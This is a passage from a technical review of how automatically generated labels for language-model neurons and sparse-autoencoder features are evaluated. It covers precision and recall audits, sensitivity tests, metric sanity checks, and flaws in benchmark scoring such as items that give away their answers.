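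*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) offers a larger test, with more than 2,000 functions whose rules are known. The functions most like features take a word and score how closely it relates to a hidden concept, such as road transport. Others return facts, such as a country's capital, sometimes with an exception for one region. GPT-4 described these functions after choosing its own inputs, seeing ten fixed examples (two that fit and eight that didn't), or both. A second model then used each description to pick the matching example out of three, so random guessing would score about 0.33.

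| Evidence available to GPT-4 | Hidden concepts | Factual relations |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs it chose | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Fixed examples | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.89 | 0.92 |

GPT-4 was good at naming a hidden concept once it had relevant examples. Without them, it tended to start with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a concept as specific as arachnids. Its low score in the first row therefore came largely from failing to find relevant examples.

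GPT-4's descriptions usually gave the general rule but could miss a small exception, such as the one for Asian countries in a function that otherwise returns each country's capital. In the road transport example, "car" and "bus" each scored 0.98 while "train" scored only 0.13, yet GPT-4 described the concept as "ground transportation vehicles", a familiar category that includes trains.

Schwettmann and colleagues report that their best agent failed to describe 48% of functions adequately. That figure includes arithmetic and text-editing functions, so it isn't an error rate for labels. The matching test can also give high scores to inexact descriptions. On the text-editing functions, GPT-4's descriptions scored 0.82, but when it had to write code for the function, the code reproduced it exactly only 23% of the time.

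All the hidden concepts in *FIND* came from a public database and had ordinary names, so the benchmark can't show how an explainer describes a rule that has no ordinary name. The scores above also come from much older models. Current ones may detect more exceptions, but a search found no rerun of *FIND* or the neuron puzzles with explainers from 2025 or 2026.

Some real features seem to follow rules that have no common name. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for first-letter features in 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they took the most selective feature that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5% of these features closely matched their letter. The features for "b" also fired on tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox", and the general pattern was roughly "the letter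 appears near the start of the token".

Even that description was approximate. One rule for "b" scored 0.93 on tokens held back for testing but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, where 1 means perfect precision and recall. An explainer shown mostly words like "book" and "bread" would probably write "words beginning with b", a familiar label that would miss part of what the feature does.

### When the familiar label is right

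A familiar label is often correct, because a model that predicts human text benefits from representing the distinctions people make in it, such as singular and plural. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that models represent such grammatical concepts in ways shared across very different languages. The paper also lists as a limitation that models probably use concepts unlike ours too, which would bias human explanations.

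A large share of familiar labels is not evidence of bias, because features can match familiar concepts. Ronge and colleagues' main coffee feature, in layer 18, fired on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, and more strongly on sentences more closely related to coffee, so "coffee" is a good label for it. Zhang and colleagues paired features with broader but still selective ones that covered most of their tokens, and 70% of the pairs formed a recognisable hierarchy, such as Reuters and CNN under news media.

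### Testing the explainer's preference directly

A direct test would have to separate the explainer's tendency to choose familiar concepts from the effect of the excerpts it receives. One way is to create artificial activations that follow a known rule and vary how well a familiar theme fits the excerpts. For example, a researcher could mark "coff" as active in 20 excerpts about coffee, then gradually replace them with excerpts about coffins. If the explainer wrote "coffee" only when every excerpt was about coffee, the problem would be how the excerpts were sampled, but if it still wrote "coffee" when half were about coffins, the problem would be its preference for a familiar theme despite contrary evidence.

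The test would also need a comparison in which the competing theme is obscure, to check that familiarity makes the difference. And the researcher would have to confirm that the explainer can recognise the odd rule when given it as an option. Otherwise, a failure might show only that the explainer can't detect the pattern.

A search found no published test of this kind for feature labels. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest one, in which Claude Opus 4.1 had to work out the roles of language model components whose roles researchers had already published. Most of these components were attention heads, which move information between tokens. For one well-known task, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Claude could list the published roles from memory without any experiments.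 One of its explanations used the original paper's term, "name mover".

Haklay and colleagues tested whether Claude was relying on memory by mixing its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy changed little until more than 70% of the results were scrambled, then fell substantially, so Claude was using the results at least in part. Its accuracy could have stayed stable at lower levels because it relied on memory or because it could still find the original pattern among the scrambled results.

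Human researchers can also apply familiar categories too broadly. An earlier paper described one attention head as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends mainly to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

Researchers could easily adapt the scrambling test to feature labels by keeping the excerpts, moving the activation marks to random tokens and asking the explainer for a new label. If the new label matched the original, the explainer was summarising the subject of the excerpts and ignoring where the feature fired.

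## Measuring a label's precision and recall

Moving the activation marks can show that a label didn't depend on where the feature fired, but a label that does depend on the marks can still be wrong. To measure how wrong, a checker collects texts that fit the label and texts on which the feature fires, then counts those that meet only one of the two conditions.

### Two sets of test texts

The first set tests precision. A person or language model that has seen only the label writes texts that fit it, and the checker runs them through the subject model to see what share of them make the unit fire. The second set tests recall. The checker draws texts on which the unit fires from a corpus, covering the whole range of activation, and has someone judge what share of them fit the label. A third measure, F1, combines the two:

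F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, so a label can't have a high F1 just by being very broad or very narrow.

As an invented example, suppose a unit's label is "days of the week". The checker writes 40 sentences that mention a day, and the unit fires on 26 of them, so precision is 0.65. Of 50 corpus excerpts on which the unit fires, 20 mention a day, so recall is 0.40. F1 is 0.52 / 1.05, or about 0.50. With only 40 sentences, the 95% margin of error on the precision is about 0.15, so small differences between labels could be due to chance. The mistakes are often more useful than the score. If the 14 sentences on which the unit didn't fire have something in common, the label needs a condition that excludes them. If the 30 excerpts that don't mention a day share a subject, the label needs a second part that covers it.

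The definitions above treat the label as a prediction and the unit's firing as the truth, as Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Other researchers treat the unit as a detector and the concept as the truth, which swaps precision and recall. Anyone comparing figures from two papers should check the formulas first.

### An audit of GPT-4's best labels

In 2023, Huang and colleagues audited the GPT-4 labels of 300 GPT-2 XL neurons, chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had scored at least 0.8 on OpenAI's simulation test.

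To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 list words or phrases (20 in the published prompt) that fit each label and write a sentence around each one. To test recall, they searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron, kept the surrounding sentences, and asked GPT-3.5 whether each word fit the label. If a phrase covered several tokens, they used the highest activation among them.

The team checked the test sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid. Most of the mistakes involved labels about spelling, because GPT-3.5 receives text as tokens rather than individual letters. The team used a short program to decide which words fit those labels, and also removed sentences that were wrong or ambiguous.

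The labels had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. On average, the neurons didn't fire on about a third of the texts that fit their labels, and half of their firings were on texts that didn't fit. Labels assigned to neurons at random had an F1 of 0.00, so GPT-4's labels did contain information about the neurons. Labels about the form of words had higher precision than the rest (0.78 against 0.62).

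The correlation between a label's F1 and its original simulation score was −0.1, so among these 300 labels, which had all passed OpenAI's threshold, a higher score was no sign of a better label. The simulation score could still be useful across all neurons, because these labels all scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation.

### What the mistakes looked like

One neuron labeled "days of the week" also fired consistently on the names of internet platforms after the word "on", as in "on Google" or "on Facebook". The days it missed had no "on" before them, as in a sentence beginning "Thursday is usually reserved for". Both kinds of mistake suggest a label about what follows "on", but that probably isn't exact either, because Huang and colleagues list "every Wednesday evening" among the correct cases for "days of the week".

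Another neuron had the label "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The team wrote pairs of sentences that differed mainly in one adjective, such as "negligible" or "drastic" before "impact on the economy". The neuron fired about as strongly on large changes as on small ones. The label was right about the subject but too narrow, because it covered only small changes. Top examples that all happened to describe small changes would have hidden this error.

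In a sample of 100 labels with recall errors, at least six involved a neuron that fired on the opposite of its label, including one labelled "below" that fired on "above". More often, the neuron fired on a coherent group of inputs unrelated to its label, which suggests a second meaning.

### How a half-wrong label can score perfectly

Huang and colleagues used an example to explain why a label can have a high simulation score but low precision. In it, a neuron fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". In a test with equal numbers of the two years, the neuron fires on half of the texts that fit the label, so precision is 0.5.

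Half of the ten excerpts in OpenAI's test set were top-activating ones. Those all contain "2000", and the label predicts them correctly. Only a random excerpt that happens to contain "2001" could expose the mistake. If a share p of the corpus contains "2001", the chance of at least one such excerpt is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

When p is 0.1%, that is about 0.5%, so a perfect scorer would give this label a perfect score more than 99 times out of 100. Test examples written from the label reveal the problem immediately, because they include "2001" by design.

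### What the counts depend on

The audit counted a neuron as firing whenever its activation was above zero. This threshold is demanding for labels written from the top examples, because a faint activation on an unrelated word lowers recall as much as a strong one.

One of the audit's results suggests that the cut-off wasn't the main problem. The team also fitted a probe, a simple classifier that for a single neuron amounts to choosing a better cut-off than zero. This raised average F1 only from 0.56 to 0.60. Probes on groups of neurons with similar labels did better, reaching 0.73 with 16 neurons. But a probe on 16 randomly chosen neurons reached 0.69, so the labels added little at that group size.

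The results also depend on the mix of test texts. The paper's formulas define precision and recall over one pool of inputs. If we pool the 90 texts from the "days of the week" example, 60 fit the label, 76 make the unit fire and 46 do both. Precision then rises from 0.65 to 0.77, recall from 0.40 to 0.61 and F1 from 0.50 to 0.68, although neither the label nor the unit has changed.

Even within the first set, the checker must choose how often each kind of text appears. The precision of 0.5 for "years 2000 and 2001" assumes equal numbers of the two years. If "2000" were three times as common as "2001" in ordinary text, the label's precision on that text would be 0.75. Equal numbers are better for finding mistakes, and natural frequencies for predicting how many false alarms a user will see. The checker should state which they used when reporting on a label.

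Vague labels cause a more basic problem, because no one can say exactly which texts fit them. More than 30% of the labels in OpenAI's release contain "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. Another label is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". Suppose the neuron fires only on periods, and the test contains ten periods, ten question marks and ten exclamation marks. Precision is 1 if the label means only periods and 0.33 if it means all three. Because the team removed ambiguous sentences, its figures mostly describe the clearer parts of each label's meaning, while people using the labels also face the unclear parts.

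The team suggested replacing ordinary language with something stricter, such as a programming language. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tries a compromise between the two. Its labels use a small set of building blocks: an exact string, a word with all its inflected forms, or a category such as colours, with optional conditions on context and order. A label can therefore distinguish the word "color" from words for colours, which the phrase "color-related words" does not. On GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, these labels were about as accurate as ordinary ones and shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 55 and 139 for the two methods they were compared with. The categories still require judgement about, for example, whether "rose" is a colour.

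For simple features, a checker can remove the judgement altogether by using exact search patterns. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) had language models turn some of their labels into regular expressions, then compared the matches with the features' firings. About half of the labels were almost perfect, with an F1 of at least 0.995. The rest, to varying degrees, covered the firings but also matched text where the feature did not fire. The check was informal, and many of the features in the study fire on a single word or punctuation mark, which suits search patterns unusually well.

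In that check, precision was lower than recall, the reverse of the 2023 audit. This could be because SAE features have fewer unrelated meanings than neurons, or because Dugan and colleagues showed their explainer examples from the whole range of activation. They describe how overly broad labels can arise. If a feature fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", and "Tom" never appears anywhere else in the corpus, the explainer will probably label the feature "Tom", and that label will get a perfect score in tests on the same corpus.

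### Does the label say what the neuron does?

Precision and recall concern what makes a unit fire, and a label can do well on both without revealing anything about the unit's effect on the model. Huang and colleagues tested effects separately, by copying activations from one run of GPT-2 XL into another:

1. Choose a task that depends on a concept and that the model gets right, such as completing "The year after 2023 is".
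2. Run the model on a second version, "The year after 2000 is", and record the activations of some neurons.
3. Run the first version again with the recorded activations in place of the neurons' own.
4. Check whether the answer changes to the one for the second version, 2001.

If the chosen neurons represent the year, swapping them should change the answer. The team built two tasks for each of several concepts, including numbers, verbs, locations and people's names, and tested 256 pairs of inputs per task. They chose neurons in each layer in three ways: by how highly GPT-4's label for the concept had scored, by how closely the neuron's activation tracked the relevant words, and at random. They swapped between 1% and 100% of the layer's neurons at a time.

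Neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer about as rarely as randomly chosen neurons, except for numbers. Even for numbers, choosing by label worked much worse than choosing by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best tracked the relevant words accounted for 80% of the effect. Choosing by activation had an advantage because it used the words in the test inputs.

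The result means that searching OpenAI's labels for "numbers" or "locations" is a poor way to find neurons to edit. It is weaker evidence that the labels misdescribe what activates a neuron, which is all OpenAI claimed they describe. The team never found a task where swapping one neuron changed the answer, so even a perfectly accurate label for a single neuron would probably have failed this test. Labels based on a unit's effect on the output are a more direct guide to what to edit.

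### When the feature is at fault

Low precision doesn't always mean the label is wrong, because the feature itself may fire inconsistently. Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test checks for this by having a language model imitate excerpts that activate the feature, then measuring how often the imitations activate it too. The test uses no label, so a bad label can't lower the result. In early trials, the team added automatically generated labels to the prompt, and the imitations activated the feature less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

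Their main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 features and kept the 2,061 that had at least 15 activating excerpts in 2 million tokens and still fired on at least 90% of those excerpts after they were cut to about 20 tokens. Of these, 1,347 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning that their automatic labels predicted their firing well. But 82 of the 1,347 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

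Most features in the paper had good sensitivity, and 94% of the highly interpretable ones scored above 0.5. Someone relying on a single highly interpretable feature still faces about a 6% chance that it will miss half or more of the texts it seems to represent. The abstract says that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, and some later writing wrongly treats this as the normal case.

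Low sensitivity could also mean that the imitations were poor, so the team ran a check on 102 texts for highly interpretable features. Raters compared each text with several excerpts that had activated the feature, without knowing where the text came from.

| Source of the text | Number | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation that failed to activate the feature | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" |
| Real activating excerpt | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
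| Imitation written for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The failed imitations looked almost as good to people as the real excerpts, and the raters judged only one of the 62 unrelated. But the feature may follow a condition that people don't notice. If all 15 excerpts for the "stop" feature had "don't" or "won't" before the verb, a rater might still accept "stop" in another setting as a good match. The check rules out most bad imitations, but it can't distinguish a feature that fires erratically from one that follows a narrower rule than its excerpts suggest. Word position also has some effect. Eight highly interpretable features had a sensitivity of zero, and the team suspects that the imitations failed for three of them because the relevant words came right at the start.

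The filter probably made the features look more reliable than a random sample would. In a separate set of 112 smaller SAEs, removing features that often failed on their own shortened excerpts raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98, according to the paper's appendix. Some of the removed features may need more than 20 tokens of context, so their low scores wouldn't prove they are unreliable.

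Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The decline appeared in all seven SAE designs tested and remained after adjusting for how often features fire. One known cause is that a specific feature can replace a general one. In a larger SAE, for example, a mathematics feature may not fire on "algebra" because there is a separate algebra feature.

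Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* and reached a different view of the cause. They studied SAEs that keep a fixed number of features, k, active at each token and set the rest to zero. When they varied k and the size of the SAE separately on GPT-2, size made almost no difference, but raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rarer features from 0.645 to 0.497. Many of these features are barely above the cut-off for staying active, so a small change in wording can push them below it. Features closest to the cut-off disappeared from 94.1% of paraphrases, and those farthest above it from 0.6%.

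Tian and colleagues had found the reverse, with higher average sensitivity in SAEs that keep more features active. The two studies used different models, SAE designs and SAE sizes, and averaged over different features, so a new SAE may not follow either trend. A paraphrase can also remove the word that a feature responds to. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* acknowledges this and treats sensitivity as a test of reliability rather than meaning.

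Running both tests on the same feature helps a checker decide what to do next. If precision is low but sensitivity is high, the label is too broad and a more exact one should work. If both are low, the feature either fails to fire on some cases at random or depends on a condition that isn't obvious from the excerpts. The checker can look for such a condition and, if none turns up, should note in the label that the feature fires on only some of the texts the label describes.

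### Scores that fail to penalise a bad label

Researchers score labels in many other ways, and some of these scores barely change when the label gets much worse. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng write 18 such measures in a common form. Each measure compares the unit's activations on a set of inputs with a list of which inputs contain the label's concept.

One example uses six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that fires on the first three. The table includes IoU, the overlap measure that La Rosa and colleagues used.

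| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall alone can't separate "pet" from "animal", and precision alone can't separate "pet" from "dog". Only IoU picks out the right answer.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests, both of which start from the correct concept for a unit. The first removes the mark from a random half of the inputs marked as containing the concept, which imitates a label that is too specific. The second marks extra inputs at random until twice as many are marked as originally, which imitates a label that is too generic. A sound measure should give a lower score in both tests. The table shows how often the score fell by at least 0.001, averaged over eight settings with image and language models.

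| Measure | Too specific | Too generic |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation on a uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |

A measure passed if it detected more than 90% of the changes, both here and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. Five measures passed: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve. The results were almost the same when the random extra inputs were replaced with a real broader category, such as "animal" for "dog".

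Most of the failures occur because units fire rarely. Suppose a unit fires on 100 of 10,000 texts, and a label covers those 100 plus 100 others. The label's precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67, but its balanced accuracy is 0.995 because it excludes 9,800 of the 9,900 texts where the unit doesn't fire.

The fourth row of the table helps explain the 2023 audit. Mixing top and random excerpts, as OpenAI did, makes the score behave more like recall on strong activations. The same formula passes on a uniform sample of inputs.

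Passing these tests is a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also checked how well each measure ranked correct labels above incorrect ones for units with known concepts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores near zero. Correlation on a uniform sample scored highest, at 0.88. F1 scored 0.81, barely above precision alone at 0.80, and correlation on a mix of top-activating and random inputs scored 0.66. F1 probably scores lower than correlation on a uniform sample because it reduces every activation to yes or no. But if a feature rarely fires, a uniform sample has to be very large to contain enough firings to measure the correlation.

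The study also warns against using only texts written from the label. Such tests usually count all other text as not fitting the label, although some of it will, and they tend to favour labels that are too specific. The 2023 audit avoids this by measuring precision on texts written from the label and recall on corpus text.

### Measuring without a fixed threshold

*FADE*, the toolkit from Puri and colleagues, avoids choosing one activation level at which a unit counts as firing. It gives each label four scores between 0 and 1:

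- Clarity is |2p − 1|, where p is the score that Kopf and colleagues used for PRISM, the probability that a text written from the label activates the unit more strongly than a random one.
- Responsiveness uses the same formula on corpus text, which a model has rated as clearly containing the concept, partly containing it or not containing it.
- Purity uses the same rated texts. For every possible threshold, it takes the share of texts above the threshold that contain the concept, then combines these shares into an average.
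- Faithfulness strengthens or weakens the unit and measures the largest resulting rise in how often the model writes about the concept.

Clarity is the closest of these to precision. Boggust and colleagues group responsiveness and purity with recall, because both start from known activations and measure how well the label fits them. Puri and colleagues describe purity in terms of precision, an example of the swapped names. Clarity and responsiveness shouldn't be used alone, because in the previous section's tests the measure behind them often failed to penalise labels that were too specific.

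Comparing several scores can show how a label is wrong. For example, one feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt" but is labeled "belt". Texts written from that label are mostly about clothing and don't activate the feature, so clarity is low. Responsiveness and purity are high because the strongly activating texts contain the word "belt". This combination suggests that the label is too broad.

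The four scores also show when labels do well only on simulation. For Llama 3.1 8B, an earlier project had trained its explainer on labels selected for high simulation scores. The top 10% of those labels by simulation score were only slightly better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. The 2023 audit found much the same with different neurons and a different test.

*FADE* discards texts that only partly contain the concept. When GPT-4o rated texts against Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma SAE features, it put 24,766 in the partial group and 19,716 in the clear one, so *FADE* calculates responsiveness and purity without more than half of the texts that have any trace of the concept. Raters also disagree most about the partial texts. GPT-4o mini, which produced most of the paper's results, matched GPT-4o on 93% of the texts without the concept, 79% of the clear ones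 and 45% of the partial ones.

Puri and colleagues compared SAEs of two sizes from the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, using 1,000 random features from each. They scored Neuronpedia's labels and labels from their own method, MaxAct\*.

| Labels | Features in the SAE | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct\* | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| MaxAct\* | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
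| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

Clarity was the lowest of the three activation scores for every set of labels, and it fell the most in the larger SAE. Many of these labels were roughly right but too imprecise for a model to write texts that activated the feature. Neurons in the same model had higher clarity (0.67) but lower purity (0.61) than the SAE features with MaxAct\* labels, as we would expect if neurons respond to more unrelated things. Their faithfulness was about 0.01, so changing one neuron almost never made the model write about the concept in the neuron's label.

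One proposed explanation for the fall in clarity is that a larger SAE divides concepts more finely, which makes each feature harder to put into words. The decline in sensitivity is another possible explanation. If features in larger SAEs fail to activate on more of the texts they seem to represent, clarity will fall even with the best possible labels. Measuring sensitivity on the same features would show how much of the fall comes from the labels.

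## Reading a routine score

Most people who use a label rely on the detection, fuzzing or simulation score published with it and don't measure its precision and recall. Huang and colleagues' audit showed that labels with very high simulation scores can fit their neurons badly. Most of the reasons involve how researchers choose and prepare the test texts.

### Random negatives are too easy

Detection tests usually draw their non-activating texts at random. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 of 1,000,000 texts, and its label fits 2,000 texts, including 600 of those 1,000. The label's recall is 600/1,000, or 0.60. Its precision is 600/2,000, or 0.30, so the feature doesn't fire on 70% of the texts that fit the label.

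Suppose a perfect scorer tests the label on 100 firing texts and 100 random non-firing ones. About 60 of the firing texts match the label. Only 1,400 of the 999,000 non-firing texts match, or 0.14%, so a sample of 100 contains 0.14 matches on average. The measured precision is 60/60.14, or about 0.998. In 87% of such tests, the sample has no false matches.

As the previous section showed, false matches barely lower balanced accuracy when a feature fires rarely. The table compares this label with two others for the same feature, one that avoids every false match and one that is much broader.

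| Label | Texts it fits | Firing texts among them | True precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,000 | 600 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.799 |
| No false matches | 600 | 600 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.800 |
| Very broad | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.995 |

Removing all 1,400 false matches raises the score by 0.001. The broad label gets by far the best score, although nine in ten of the texts it fits don't activate the feature.

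In principle, a reader can recover the true precision from a balanced test. If p is the share of all texts on which the feature fires, R is the label's recall and F is the share of non-firing texts that fit the label, then

precision = R·p / (R·p + F·(1 − p)).

With p = 0.001, R = 0.60 and F = 0.0014, the precision is 0.30. But 100 random texts are too few to measure an F that small. If none of them fits the label, the true F could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), and the precision could be anywhere from 0.02 to 1. A checker would need about 7,100 random negatives to find ten false matches.

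In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) report that a label covering every "stop" gets a high simulation score even for a feature like the one described earlier, which fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "can't". They write that the score depends disproportionately on recall, and that the problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become rarer and more specific. The arithmetic above shows why. If the feature, its label and their overlap were all ten times rarer, precision would still be 0.30, but 100 random texts would contain only 0.014 false matches on average.

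Gao and colleagues found it too expensive to measure precision with GPT-4 as the simulator, so they used a cruder kind of label, made up of short token patterns with wildcards. A program takes a text that activates the feature and finds the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation. It then replaces any token that doesn't matter with a wildcard. Such patterns can't express an idea like "sarcasm", but a computer can search for them in any amount of text and count both kinds of error. One published feature has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56 on this measure, and another has 0.06 and 0.05.

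### Close negatives

A harder test uses close negatives, which are texts that resemble the activating examples or fit the label but leave the feature inactive. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random negatives can't show whether a feature fires on a word everywhere or only in one context, because the word seldom occurs in them. They suggest looking for counterexamples among texts that activate a similar feature, meaning one with a nearby direction in the SAE's decoder.

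Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, find close negatives by searching for similar sentences, then use them to try to falsify a label. They also have the explainer write each label as separate components, which leaves room for a second meaning, and revise it repeatedly in a branching search. They report that the new format and the branching search both produced better labels, and that the close negatives exposed biases in existing methods. Close negatives make the test stricter without improving the label themselves, so researchers who adopt them should expect scores to fall.

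How far scores fall depends on how close the negatives are. Suppose all 1,400 false matches in the example are among the 20,000 non-firing texts most similar to the firing ones. A sample of 100 from that pool contains about seven false matches, so measured precision is 60/67, or 0.90. If the pool is the nearest 2,800 texts and still includes all 1,400 false matches, the sample contains about 50, and measured precision drops to 60/110, or 0.55. Both figures are higher than the true precision of 0.30. Close negatives are useful for finding faults and for comparing labels on the same items, but scores aren't comparable between papers that chose their negatives differently.

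### Testing on the strongest examples again

The choice of activating texts can hide a different fault. In the snow-and-dogs example, the label "snow" scored 0.515 on contexts drawn from every decile. The same label scores 1 if a perfect scorer tests it on the unit's 100 strongest contexts and 100 unrelated ones. This test selects activating texts the same way they were selected for writing the label, so it can't reveal what that selection left out.

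Studies with human raters often have the same weakness. In *Beyond Top Activations*, published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, Oikarinen and colleagues instead estimated the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the labelled concept across all 50,000 images in a test set. Having people check every image for one label would cost about $600. A small random sample can't replace the full set, because it may contain no images of the concept.

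Their solution is importance sampling. An image-text matching model called SigLIP first guesses which images contain the concept. The sampling then favours images in proportion to

|ā(x) · c̄(x)|

where ā is the neuron's activation on image x and c̄ is SigLIP's guess, both measured as distances from their averages. This picks out images that contain the concept and strongly activate the neuron, but it can also pick out images that contain the concept while the neuron is quiet. One draw in five ignores the guesses and is uniform. To keep the estimate unbiased, an image that is 20 times as likely to appear as it would be in a uniform sample counts for one-twentieth as much. The method needed about 13 times fewer images for the same accuracy.

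The raters were also wrong about 23% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues handle this with Bayes' rule. If a concept appears in 5% of images and two of three raters say they see it, the probability that it is there is only 0.15. If all three say so, the probability is 0.66. A majority vote would treat the concept as certainly present in both cases, and for a rare concept most of its positives could be errors. Using Bayes' rule cut the ratings needed by about a factor of three. Together, the two techniques reduced the cost of the study from about $90,000 to $2,160.

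That paid for 1,000 labels, from five labelling methods applied to 100 neurons in each of two image models. Oikarinen and Weng's method, Linear Explanations, did best even when limited to one concept per neuron. Two methods that use large language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is partly because those methods focus on strongly activating images and produce labels that are too specific, and partly because their labels vary more in quality. The best average correlations were only about 0.2.

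The winning method shares authors with the evaluation, and both use SigLIP. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, also reports results from combining the ratings without SigLIP's guesses. Linear Explanations still led, by 0.178 to 0.158 on one model and 0.151 to 0.123 on the other. The lead is modest, given standard errors between 0.01 and 0.02. The methods also differ in many ways besides the images they use, so the comparison can't show how much focusing on top images lowers a method's score.

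The earlier version suggests that methods based on language models might do better on SAE features, whose strongest examples are more representative. The sampling method should also work on text, with a language model in place of SigLIP. Sampling in proportion to the square of the activation also clearly beat uniform sampling, and it doesn't require a second model.

### Items that give the answer away

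A scorer can also do well without using the label if something about the test items reveals the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Nearly all the runs came from two scorers, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B.

In a typical run, the scorer judges 20 activating excerpts and five non-activating ones, each with some tokens marked. Neuronpedia cuts most activating excerpts to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so in 91.3% of them the peak is in the centre. The program marks every token with at least 30% of the excerpt's maximum activation, which nearly always includes the central one. In non-activating excerpts, the program chooses which positions to mark with a random-number generator that restarts from the same seed each time. The marks therefore fall in the same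 places in every excerpt, almost never in the centre. Non-activating excerpts also have more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9 in activating ones.

Chen compared the language models with simple rules that ignore both the label and the text:

| How the excerpts are judged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language models that read the label | 0.838 |
| "Yes" if the central token has a mark | 0.979 |
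| The same rule, if the negatives' marks were at random positions | 0.880 |
| A rule based only on the number of marks | 0.969 |

Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code and had to infer the version and the seed. If the seed is wrong, the central-token rule beats the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs (third row), which could be chance. The rule based on the number of marks doesn't depend on the seed, so it is the stronger evidence that the items give away their answers.

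The language models showed little sign of exploiting the central token. On a set of 50 features, Chen found 16 items per scorer where the position of the marks pointed to the wrong answer, and each of the three scorers got 14 or 15 right. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks. They were somewhat more accurate on features where counting marks worked well, but those features may have been easier to label.

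Chen also tested whether the flaw changes which features look best, using simulation and a commercial model called Jev, which chooses among fixed answers. For 49 features, the average score was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's excerpts and 0.331 on ordinary text cut at random points. Other differences between the two sets, such as length, could explain part of the drop. The features ranked similarly on both sets, with a correlation of 0.73. The test didn't show that the position of the peak had reordered them, but it could have missed a small effect. On artificial data, it reliably detected reordering only when the position of the peak accounted for at least 70% of the score.

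Chen's results show that a fuzzing score of 0.84 on these items is weak evidence about a label, because a rule can reach that score without one. They don't show that the published rankings are wrong. Running the same scorer on the same items with another feature's label tests whether the score depends on the label. When Chen shuffled the labels on the ordinary text, Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013 and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.194 to 0.019, so both models were clearly using the labels.

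Other tools have similar flaws. In the version of Delphi that Chen examined, the program always marks the 25th of 32 tokens in a non-activating excerpt, so a rule that classifies an excerpt as activating whenever that token is unmarked scores 0.978. Because of how Delphi restarts its random draws, ten of the 50 test excerpts for every feature had also already appeared in the explainer's prompt.

For simulation, the problem is the mixture of top and random excerpts. Chen splits the correlation into two parts:

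r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

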